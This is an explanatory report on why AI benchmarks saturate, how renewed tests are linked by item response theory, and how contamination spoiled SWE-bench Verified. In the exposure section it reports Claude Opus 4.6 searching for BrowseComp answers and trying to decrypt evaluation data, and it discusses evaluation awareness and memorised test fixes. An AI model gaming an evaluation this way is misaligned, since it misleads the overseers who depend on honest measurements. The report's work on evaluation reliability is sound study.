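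Top models' scores can bunch together even when a test is still hard. On LiveBench, a regularly updated suite, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%, and the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation: the scores don't separate the best models, but they are still well below the test's ceiling. The test may become useful again if a new kind of model pulls ahead. The formula has no term for the ceiling, so the index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation. A saturated suite needs harder questions, whereas a stagnant one may need more questions or a corrected answer key.

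### The survey of 60 suites

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 test suites, including 14 where it was very high. They took suites from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited suites and some that filled gaps, and kept only text-based ones with usable leaderboards.

Of the suites released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The increase with age was not statistically significant.

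A weak effect of age is surprising, and it conflicts with the exponential model, which assumes a constant failure rate. That model predicts that more suites would be saturated after 60 months than the 54.5% the survey found. The slowest rate compatible with the youngest group's 42.9% assumes that every suite in that group was exactly 24 months old. At that rate, 75% of suites would be saturated after 60 months. If the youngest suites were 12 months old on average, 94% would be saturated by then.

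The most likely explanation is how the survey selected suites. Suites taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and every suite needed a reasonably current leaderboard. An old suite that every model had mastered would probably have been excluded, because developers have little reason to keep reporting it. If so, the survey understates how many old suites have saturated. Suites also differ in initial difficulty, so those still in use after five years may be the ones that started out harder. Because the survey is a single snapshot, it doesn't show when each suite saturated, and a recalibration interval can't be calculated without those dates.

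When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions shrink the standard error. With ten times as many questions and the same five scores, MATH-500's index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. Still, a longer test does separate models better, so test makers who want a suite to last have good reason to write more questions.

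Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no measurable difference. Multiple-choice suites were about as saturated as those with free answers, and suites built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual suites looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. A suite's citation count was no longer related to saturation once the analysis took age into account.

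Strikingly, private test sets did no better than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly conclude that test makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 suites were private, far too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Suites written by experts did hold up better than others of similar age, but the groups again differed in age, and the paper can't fully separate the effect of age from that of expert authorship.

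### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released in November 2024 because older tests no longer separated the leading models. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a group of 50 research-level problems. Most of the contributors were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small research project and turned it into one question with an automatically checkable answer. Epoch suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, recounts this history and reports that Epoch had declared Tier 4 saturated by 12 September 2026, 14 months after its launch.

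The early scores come from Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) and two Epoch AI newsletters, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The later scores come from the article by 量子位.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
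| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Tier 4 looked very hard for more than half of its life. The share of its problems that had been solved then rose from about a third to nearly all in roughly half a year. An annual review in July 2026 would have come when few problems were still unsolved.

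Part of the jump came from corrections to the test. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 had faults. If every fault caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. Model scores would have bunched below that level, and people might have concluded that AI had reached its limit in research mathematics when errors in the answer key were holding scores down.

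"Saturated" here means that at least one model has solved each problem at least once. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to missing one of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, and Claude Fable 5's 90.2% corresponds to missing four. A difference of three problems on a test this small is 1.4 standard errors by the usual formula, so Tier 4 couldn't reliably separate the two models even before the last problem was solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

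Counting the problems a model solves at least once across several runs gives earlier warning that a test is becoming too easy than scoring a single run does. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Developers of safety tests could track this count with little extra work, since they often run each test several times anyway.

### Other tests that were meant to last

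Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). According to Epoch AI, it was a response to models' near-perfect scores on existing tests, and nearly 1,000 experts competed for a $500,000 prize pool to supply its 2,500 questions. Models answered fewer than 10% correctly at launch, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam results*. When Akhtar and colleagues took their snapshot, the top five models were spread over 11.4 points and the saturation index was only 0.22. In November 2026, 22 months after the test was introduced, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 working with tools, which still leaves some room for improvement.

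Academic publication is slow by comparison. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, appeared in *Nature* a year after the exam it describes. A similar delay would have taken up most of the 14 months in which Tier 4 was useful.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dates from November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 38.8%. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's newer models score 94% and that the company considers the test saturated, so it lasted under three years. Earlier models progressed at a similar pace, outperforming people on SuperGLUE, a 2019 suite of language tasks, within 18 months.

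These dates may have been hard to predict from earlier scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the best scores over time on five well-known tests. For GPQA Diamond, an S-shaped curve fitted best, with a ceiling of 92%, which the 94% score has since passed. For HumanEval, a coding test, the fitted ceiling was 104%, which is an impossible score. Scores on two mathematics tests were closer to a straight line, which has no ceiling. Each fit used only seven to ten data points, and with so few, a curve can match past scores well but be a poor guide to when a test will become too easy.

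Forecasters also underestimated Tier 4 scores. On the prediction site Manifold, people bet on what the best score would be by the end of 2026. A May 2026 copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* shows 60–70% as the most likely result and a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 passed 90% within months. The forecasters may not have foreseen how much the corrections would raise scores, although the market's rules did allow for a corrected version.

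### A model of declining validity

Why would a test last for a long time and then fail quickly? Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple mathematical model. A model's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus two kinds of error:

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

Here $\xi$ is systematic bias (for example, from leaked questions), $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $B$ is the validity of the test. As $B$ falls, the noise grows, and users can infer less about the models from a given difference between two scores.

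Validity is the sum of what the individual items contribute:

$$B = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j)$$

For each item $j$, $\theta_j$ is its difficulty, $z_j$ is how far developers or models already know it, and $\omega_j$ is how much it matters to the people using the test. The function $\phi$ has a single peak at zero, so an item contributes most when its difficulty matches $c$, the capability of the best models. These models all get much easier items right and all fail much harder ones.

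Esposito and Zhang leave the shape of $\phi$ open, but a bell curve, $e^{-x^2/2}$, shows how the model behaves. Take a test of five equally important items with difficulties from 1 to 5, and assume that none has leaked:

| Capability of the best models | Validity $B$ | Noise compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3.3 times |
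| 7 | 0.15 | 17 times |

Capability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. The first increase adds almost no noise to the scores, while the last makes them about five times noisier. If capability grows steadily, the test therefore behaves like an instrument that wears out, with a Weibull $\beta$ above 1. It needs more frequent checks as it ages, because good performance over the past year is weak evidence about the next six months. Tier 4's record fits this pattern, although one test isn't enough to confirm it.

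The model also covers tests that are too hard. Epoch's successor to Tier 4 is a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, in the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, so the test can't yet rank those four. Such a test is useful mainly because it will separate models later, and a test maker who wants continuous coverage has to release it before the old one saturates.

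Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacing tests will become steadily more expensive, because hard items need scarce experts and the cost of an item rises ever faster with its difficulty. The maker of a test captures only part of its value to society, so it spends less on keeping the test valid than would be best for everyone. Both conclusions follow from the paper's assumptions. Its data, from the expert-labour platform micro1, cover the premium that such experts command, not how fast any test loses validity. The model therefore describes the shape of the decline but not its timing.

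The Erdős problems are a partial counterexample on cost, because nobody had to write new problems for the test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 from a list of 652 unsolved problems, and Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check any solution. Hard tests can be cheap to create where unsolved problems are plentiful and checking is automatic, but running this one was more expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and further attempts, which raised Astra's total to five solved problems, brought the bill to more than $220,000. Most fields relevant to AI safety have no such automatic checker, so the argument about scarce experts may hold better there.

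Another weakness of the model is that it reduces capability to one number, $c$. Krakauer's analysis suggests that this was a fair approximation until recently. Across four tests, a single common factor explained 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% of the variation between those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, so the drop could be due to chance. If it is real, models are becoming more specialised, and a suite could become too easy for one developer's models while it is still hard enough for another's.

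### Cyber and biology tests

Saturation matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers use low scores on them to argue that a model is safe to release. Public tests of hacking skill already seem to be too easy. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if people think the public tests are useless. Constantin also cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months.

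GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved nearly all of OpenAI's 63 hacking challenges in August. ExploitBench tests whether a model can use weaknesses in software to run code of its own choosing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 100% on ExploitBench and describes the test as saturated.

OpenAI then had experts inside and outside the company assess Astra's cyber abilities. It was also concerned that models might already know about old software flaws, so it added two new benchmarks, including an internal edition of ExploitBench that starts from June 2026. Using new flaws addresses the concern about prior knowledge, but it doesn't necessarily make the test harder. A model that can exploit almost any flaw of a certain kind will soon score near 100% on new flaws of that kind too.

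Biology tests show that a test can stop being useful for ruling out a danger long before scores approach 100%. On the 350-question virology test, OpenAI's threshold for a strong expert is 31%. To be 95% confident that a model's true score is below that threshold, allowing for chance in the choice of questions, the company would need the model to score about 27% or less. Above that, the test can no longer support the claim that the model falls short of the expert level, even though the model may still get more than two-thirds of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues' index might show no problem with such a test.

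OpenAI's 60-question biology test has also become too easy, at least when refusals count as successes. The developer then has to find a harder test, or assume that the model has the capability and rely on safeguards.

A saturated capability test still has uses. It shows that a model can do at least what the questions require, which is enough to justify safeguards. It can also still separate smaller and older models, because the index covers only the top five. An old suite can serve as a routine check too, since a drop from 98% to 80% in a new version means something has changed in the model or the test setup. But a score of 98% doesn't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test, and two models with that score may differ greatly in the harm they could do.

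A near-perfect score may be the goal in tests of safe behaviour. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is good news when a test is valid and the models really have mastered the task. But the number of prompts limits what a perfect safety score can show. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of unsafe answers is still about 1.5%, or 15,000 in a million. Two models with perfect scores could therefore have very different failure rates. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts with no failures, and even that result would apply only to requests like the ones in the test.

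## How much do results change when a test is renewed?

Renewing a test can change the same model's result by half or more. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and retested some models, GPT-5's result rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's result fell by 57%.

### How METR fits a time horizon

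*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. To measure that time, METR hires people with relevant professional experience to attempt each task, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

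The AI model then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, $p$, to the logarithm of the human time, $t$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fit estimates two numbers for each model, $h$ and $\beta$. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope, $\beta$, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.

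The curve also gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only 71 minutes, yet the curve still predicts success on 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. It also reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of a given length are in the suite, and renewing the test changes those tasks.

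### Time Horizon 1.1

The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and left 102 unchanged, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the alterations and removals dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

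METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer available, the oldest would have needed major changes to the tools around them, and others had been far behind the best models when they came out. For seven models METR lists the old and new horizons side by side:

| Model | First version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
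| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test because the old intervals were very wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5). Even so, the new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell just outside its old interval.

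The new estimates are lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the best horizon fell from 165 days to 131, so yearly growth rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold with no change in the models. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models to calculate that.

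METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

To find out how much of this change came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the new software, and on the new tasks the two systems gave similar results (116 and 119 minutes for o3). But GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old system, and METR suspects that its instructions and tools helped them perform slightly better. A test maker who changed the tasks and the software together without such a comparison could not separate their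 effects.

### A correction to the curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat. METR had kept the result of every attempt, so it could refit all the curves without running any model again.

The slope has a large effect on a model's estimated horizon when there are few results on long tasks. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and there is no other evidence, its horizon is four hours with a slope of 1 and ten hours with a slope of 0.6. Results on longer tasks would show which slope is right, but the suite has few tasks long enough to test a strong model this way. In an analysis later that month, METR found that the mistake had raised the horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and had less effect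 on those in between.

In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model passed them all, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. It fell despite the better record because the failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed its 50% point further out. METR then fitted other reasonable curves to the model's actual results, and the horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. For most other models, the horizons varied less.

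A few tasks can change the result as much as the choice of curve does. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven when the 15% of tasks that METR has made public were left out. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research engineering tasks, at which the model seems unusually good.

Horizon estimates also become imprecise near the top of the suite, because success rates there change little as the horizon grows and are measured on few tasks. On eight-hour tasks, a model with a slope of 0.6 should succeed 56% of the time if its horizon is 12 hours and 66% if it is 24 hours. Doubling the horizon adds only ten percentage points, while the standard error on a success rate from 31 long tasks is up to nine points.

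The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that four-fifths of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. Guesses for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, since a task often ranks among the longest because someone overestimated it. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The move to version 1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21%, a larger change than in any of these variations, so the trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to how analysts treat the human times.

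### Ten months between versions

METR released its first suite in March 2025, version 1.1 in January 2026 and a larger update in November 2026, so each version lasted about ten months. Version 1.1 worked well for much less time than that. When METR released it, they acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks the latest models could not already do. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

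Opus 4.6, which came out in February, best illustrates the problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, the top of that interval is about 16 months of progress ahead of the bottom. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the estimate literally. She called the test suite nearly saturated and wrote that different levels of capability were hard to tell apart in that range.

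The first suite had the same problem at shorter task lengths. It estimated just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of 21 hours. The added long tasks in version 1.1 reduced the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but models soon became too capable for that improvement to last.

METR's public series then stopped for about six months. In the summer, its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every release, so saturation may not be the only reason for the gap. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks that included a machine-learning speed contest and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to judge.

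*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

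The update also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. People still have to do the creative part of renewing a test, which limits how often METR can update its tests.

### Putting old and new scores on one scale

METR linked the first two versions of its test by running the same models on both. This works better for AI than for people, because a person may learn from the first version but a model with fixed weights does not.

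The seven models in the table above show what such a link looks like. Their average change is close to zero, so multiplying every old horizon by one number wouldn't help. What changed is the spread: on a logarithmic scale, the new horizons are spread 27% more widely than the old ones. Matching both the average and the spread gives a conversion formula, with horizons in minutes:

$$h_{\text{new}} \approx 0.33 \times h_{\text{old}}^{1.27}$$

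METR's table lists an old horizon of 1.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, but no new one. The formula gives a new horizon of about 2.3 hours. The extra spread is almost exactly the factor by which the post-2023 doubling time shortened (165/131, or 1.26), but nearly all of that spread comes from the two versions of GPT-4. Among the five newer models the spread grew by only 6%, so a conversion for recent models would be closer to adding about a fifth to the old horizon.

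Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it on a new test. Test designers can instead keep some items, called anchor items, in both versions and use them to connect the two scales. Exam boards do this when different groups of students take different versions of an exam.

Most of these methods use item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together, from the record of who passed what. In the two-parameter version, the chance that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

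$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, $a_j$, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability goes past that difficulty. METR's curve has the same shape, with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long humans take instead of estimating it from the models' results.

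Nguyen and Fithian tested that shortcut by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain why the estimates for the two GPT-4 models moved so much in version 1.1. Both models have horizons in or near the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against time again when longer tasks are added to a test.

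IRT abilities have no natural zero or unit, so fitting the old and new versions separately produces two different scales. The anchors supply the conversion:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B, \qquad A = \frac{\text{SD}(b_{\text{old}})}{\text{SD}(b_{\text{new}})}, \qquad B = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - A\,\bar{b}_{\text{new}}$$

The means and standard deviations (SD) are those of the anchor items' difficulties. A made-up example with five anchors shows how it works and how it can go wrong. To keep it simple, assume that both scales have the same unit, so $A = 1$ and $B$ is just the average difference:

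| Anchor item | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The difference is about 1.0 for each of the first four anchor items. The fifth has become much easier relative to the others, perhaps because its answer leaked. Including it raises $B$ from 1.03 to 1.32, which would raise every converted score by about 0.3. Before linking, the test maker should therefore compare the differences, remove any item whose difference is far from the rest, and recalculate $B$.

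This check only finds items that have shifted relative to the rest. If all five answers had leaked at once, the differences would still match, and the conversion would overstate every new model's ability. The best protection is to link the tests both ways, by keeping anchor items and by rerunning a few old models from before any leak. If the two methods give different conversions, something has happened to the anchors or to the test conditions. METR's 102 unchanged tasks and 14 rerun models would allow this comparison.

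### Shorter safety tests

IRT can also be used to shorten a test, which makes it cheaper to run often and on more models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, with 192 language models and 5,255 items.

For three of the benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate the full score with 18–34% less error than ten items picked at random. The saving is 97–99%. One of the three, HarmBench, has 296 harmful requests that a model should refuse, and another, OR-Bench-Hard, has 1,318 harmless requests that merely look harmful. The method chooses items as it goes. After each answer it updates its estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the item that carries the most information at that level:

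$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P(1-P)$$

The advantage over random selection shrinks as the test gets longer. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A developer who can run 50 prompts per benchmark may not need IRT to estimate a score, but would still need IRT to link test versions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the chosen items may not stay informative for future models. The item information formula shows why this is likely. When two items match today's models in difficulty, one with discrimination 2 carries four times as much information as one with discrimination 1 (1.0 against 0.25), so the method is more likely to choose it. If later models are two units higher in ability, the first item's information drops to 0.07 and the second's only to 0.10. The items that best separate today's models therefore lose information fastest as models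 improve. Because a fixed short test relies on these items, it becomes uninformative sooner than the full benchmark, and the test maker should keep the whole pool and choose from it again as models improve.

Some items also separate the models well only by luck, because there are thousands of items and fewer than 200 models. The 25 AdvBench items that best separated one half of the models kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half without a statistical correction, and 68% with it.

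A short test is better at detecting change than at showing that a model is safe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40 items could tell apart 99.5% of the pairs in a group of 134 models on at least one benchmark, so those items could serve as a check set, run often to see whether a full recalibration is needed. But ten safe answers out of ten, on their own, are compatible with an unsafe rate as high as 26%.

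The paper also found a limit to linking. A single "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, because refusing more raises a model's score on the first and lowers it on the second. If a test maker renews a mixed safety test and changes the proportions of these two kinds of item, no conversion formula can put the old and new total scores on one scale, because the totals measure different things, so each ability needs its own anchors and link.

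### Frequent renewal against comparability

Every renewal adds some error to comparisons over time. If each link between the old and new versions of a test is off by 10% on average and the errors are independent, the total error after a year is about 14% with two renewals and about 35% with twelve. Renewal is also slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model it measures, so rerunning 14 models one at a time would take between three and seven months.

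Delaying renewal created more uncertainty than renewal changed the results, at least in METR's case. The largest change in the table was for GPT-4, whose horizon fell by a factor of 2.4, while the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 on the nearly saturated suite spanned a factor of 12. A test maker who delays renewal to keep scores comparable may end up with scores that can't be compared, because the old test no longer separates the models.

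It helps to run the old and new versions of a test side by side for a while. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends both test suites that change over time and panels that follow models on a locked version. The new version then measures the strongest models, and the locked one shows whether the others have really changed. The overlap has to start while several models still score in the middle of both versions, because once the best models score at the top of the old version, their results can no longer link it to the new one.

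Thresholds based on a test also need review when the test is renewed. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5 was below that limit on METR's first suite, at 138 minutes, and above it on version 1.1, at 214 minutes. The conversion formula would raise the limit to about four hours, and GPT-5 would stay below it. Whether the company should raise the limit depends on why it chose three hours. The limit should move with the scale if the company wanted to catch models more capable than those it had already judged safe. But if it was worried about what a model could do with three hours' worth of skilled work, the limit should stay at three hours, and the better measurement shows that GPT-5 needed the safeguards from the start.

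## How soon does exposure spoil a test?

Exposure can spoil part of a test before its maker publishes it, because many items come from web pages that models have already trained on. Besides this contamination, models can learn what tests look like in general, which leads to evaluation awareness. New items fix contamination but may do little about evaluation awareness.

### How test items reach a model

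Exposure happens most simply when a test maker posts the questions and answers online and a developer collects that page, among others, to train its next model. Deleting the page later doesn't help much if other people have copied the items into papers, code repositories and forum posts.

Answers can also be online even when the test is not. If a test maker builds an item from a real software bug, the fix, the discussion around it and the release notes are usually already public.

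Models with web access can look for answers during the test, which filtering the training data can't prevent. The online post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 searched for the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and tried to decrypt the evaluation data.

Safety training can also spoil a safety test, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and may use public sets of such requests to do it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, describe a related loop at AI companies, in which developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new evaluations, then improve the model until it does well on them. A test that a developer uses this way gradually becomes part of training, even if none of its items enter the training data.

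### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench, a test of software engineering released in 2023. Each problem is an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and that the rest of the program still runs.

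Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and many problem descriptions were too vague. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and in August 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. A reliable test mattered to OpenAI's safety work because, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

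By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising, with the best going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

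The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had various faults. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix fails if its function has any other name.

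The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model had already scored 80.9%.

But models were solving some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description. The model's reasoning included the fact that the software project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field's progress over the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't attribute all 31 to exposure, but it found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. When the description is vague and the hidden test is strict, a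 programmer has to remember the original fix to pass. Scores therefore depended more on memory as models approached the ceiling.

To see how far the issue extended, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 was given the answer and had up to 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorized. A judge model rated each reply, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

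OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro for now, because its probe found that contamination there was rarer and milder, and that no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The 18 months that SWE-bench Verified lasted don't measure how long contamination took, because the fixes were public before the test existed. Any model trained on those projects' code could have learned them. A test made from public material is first exposed when its answers go online. Exposure then increases in jumps, each time a developer trains a model on newer data.

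### What the detection methods can show

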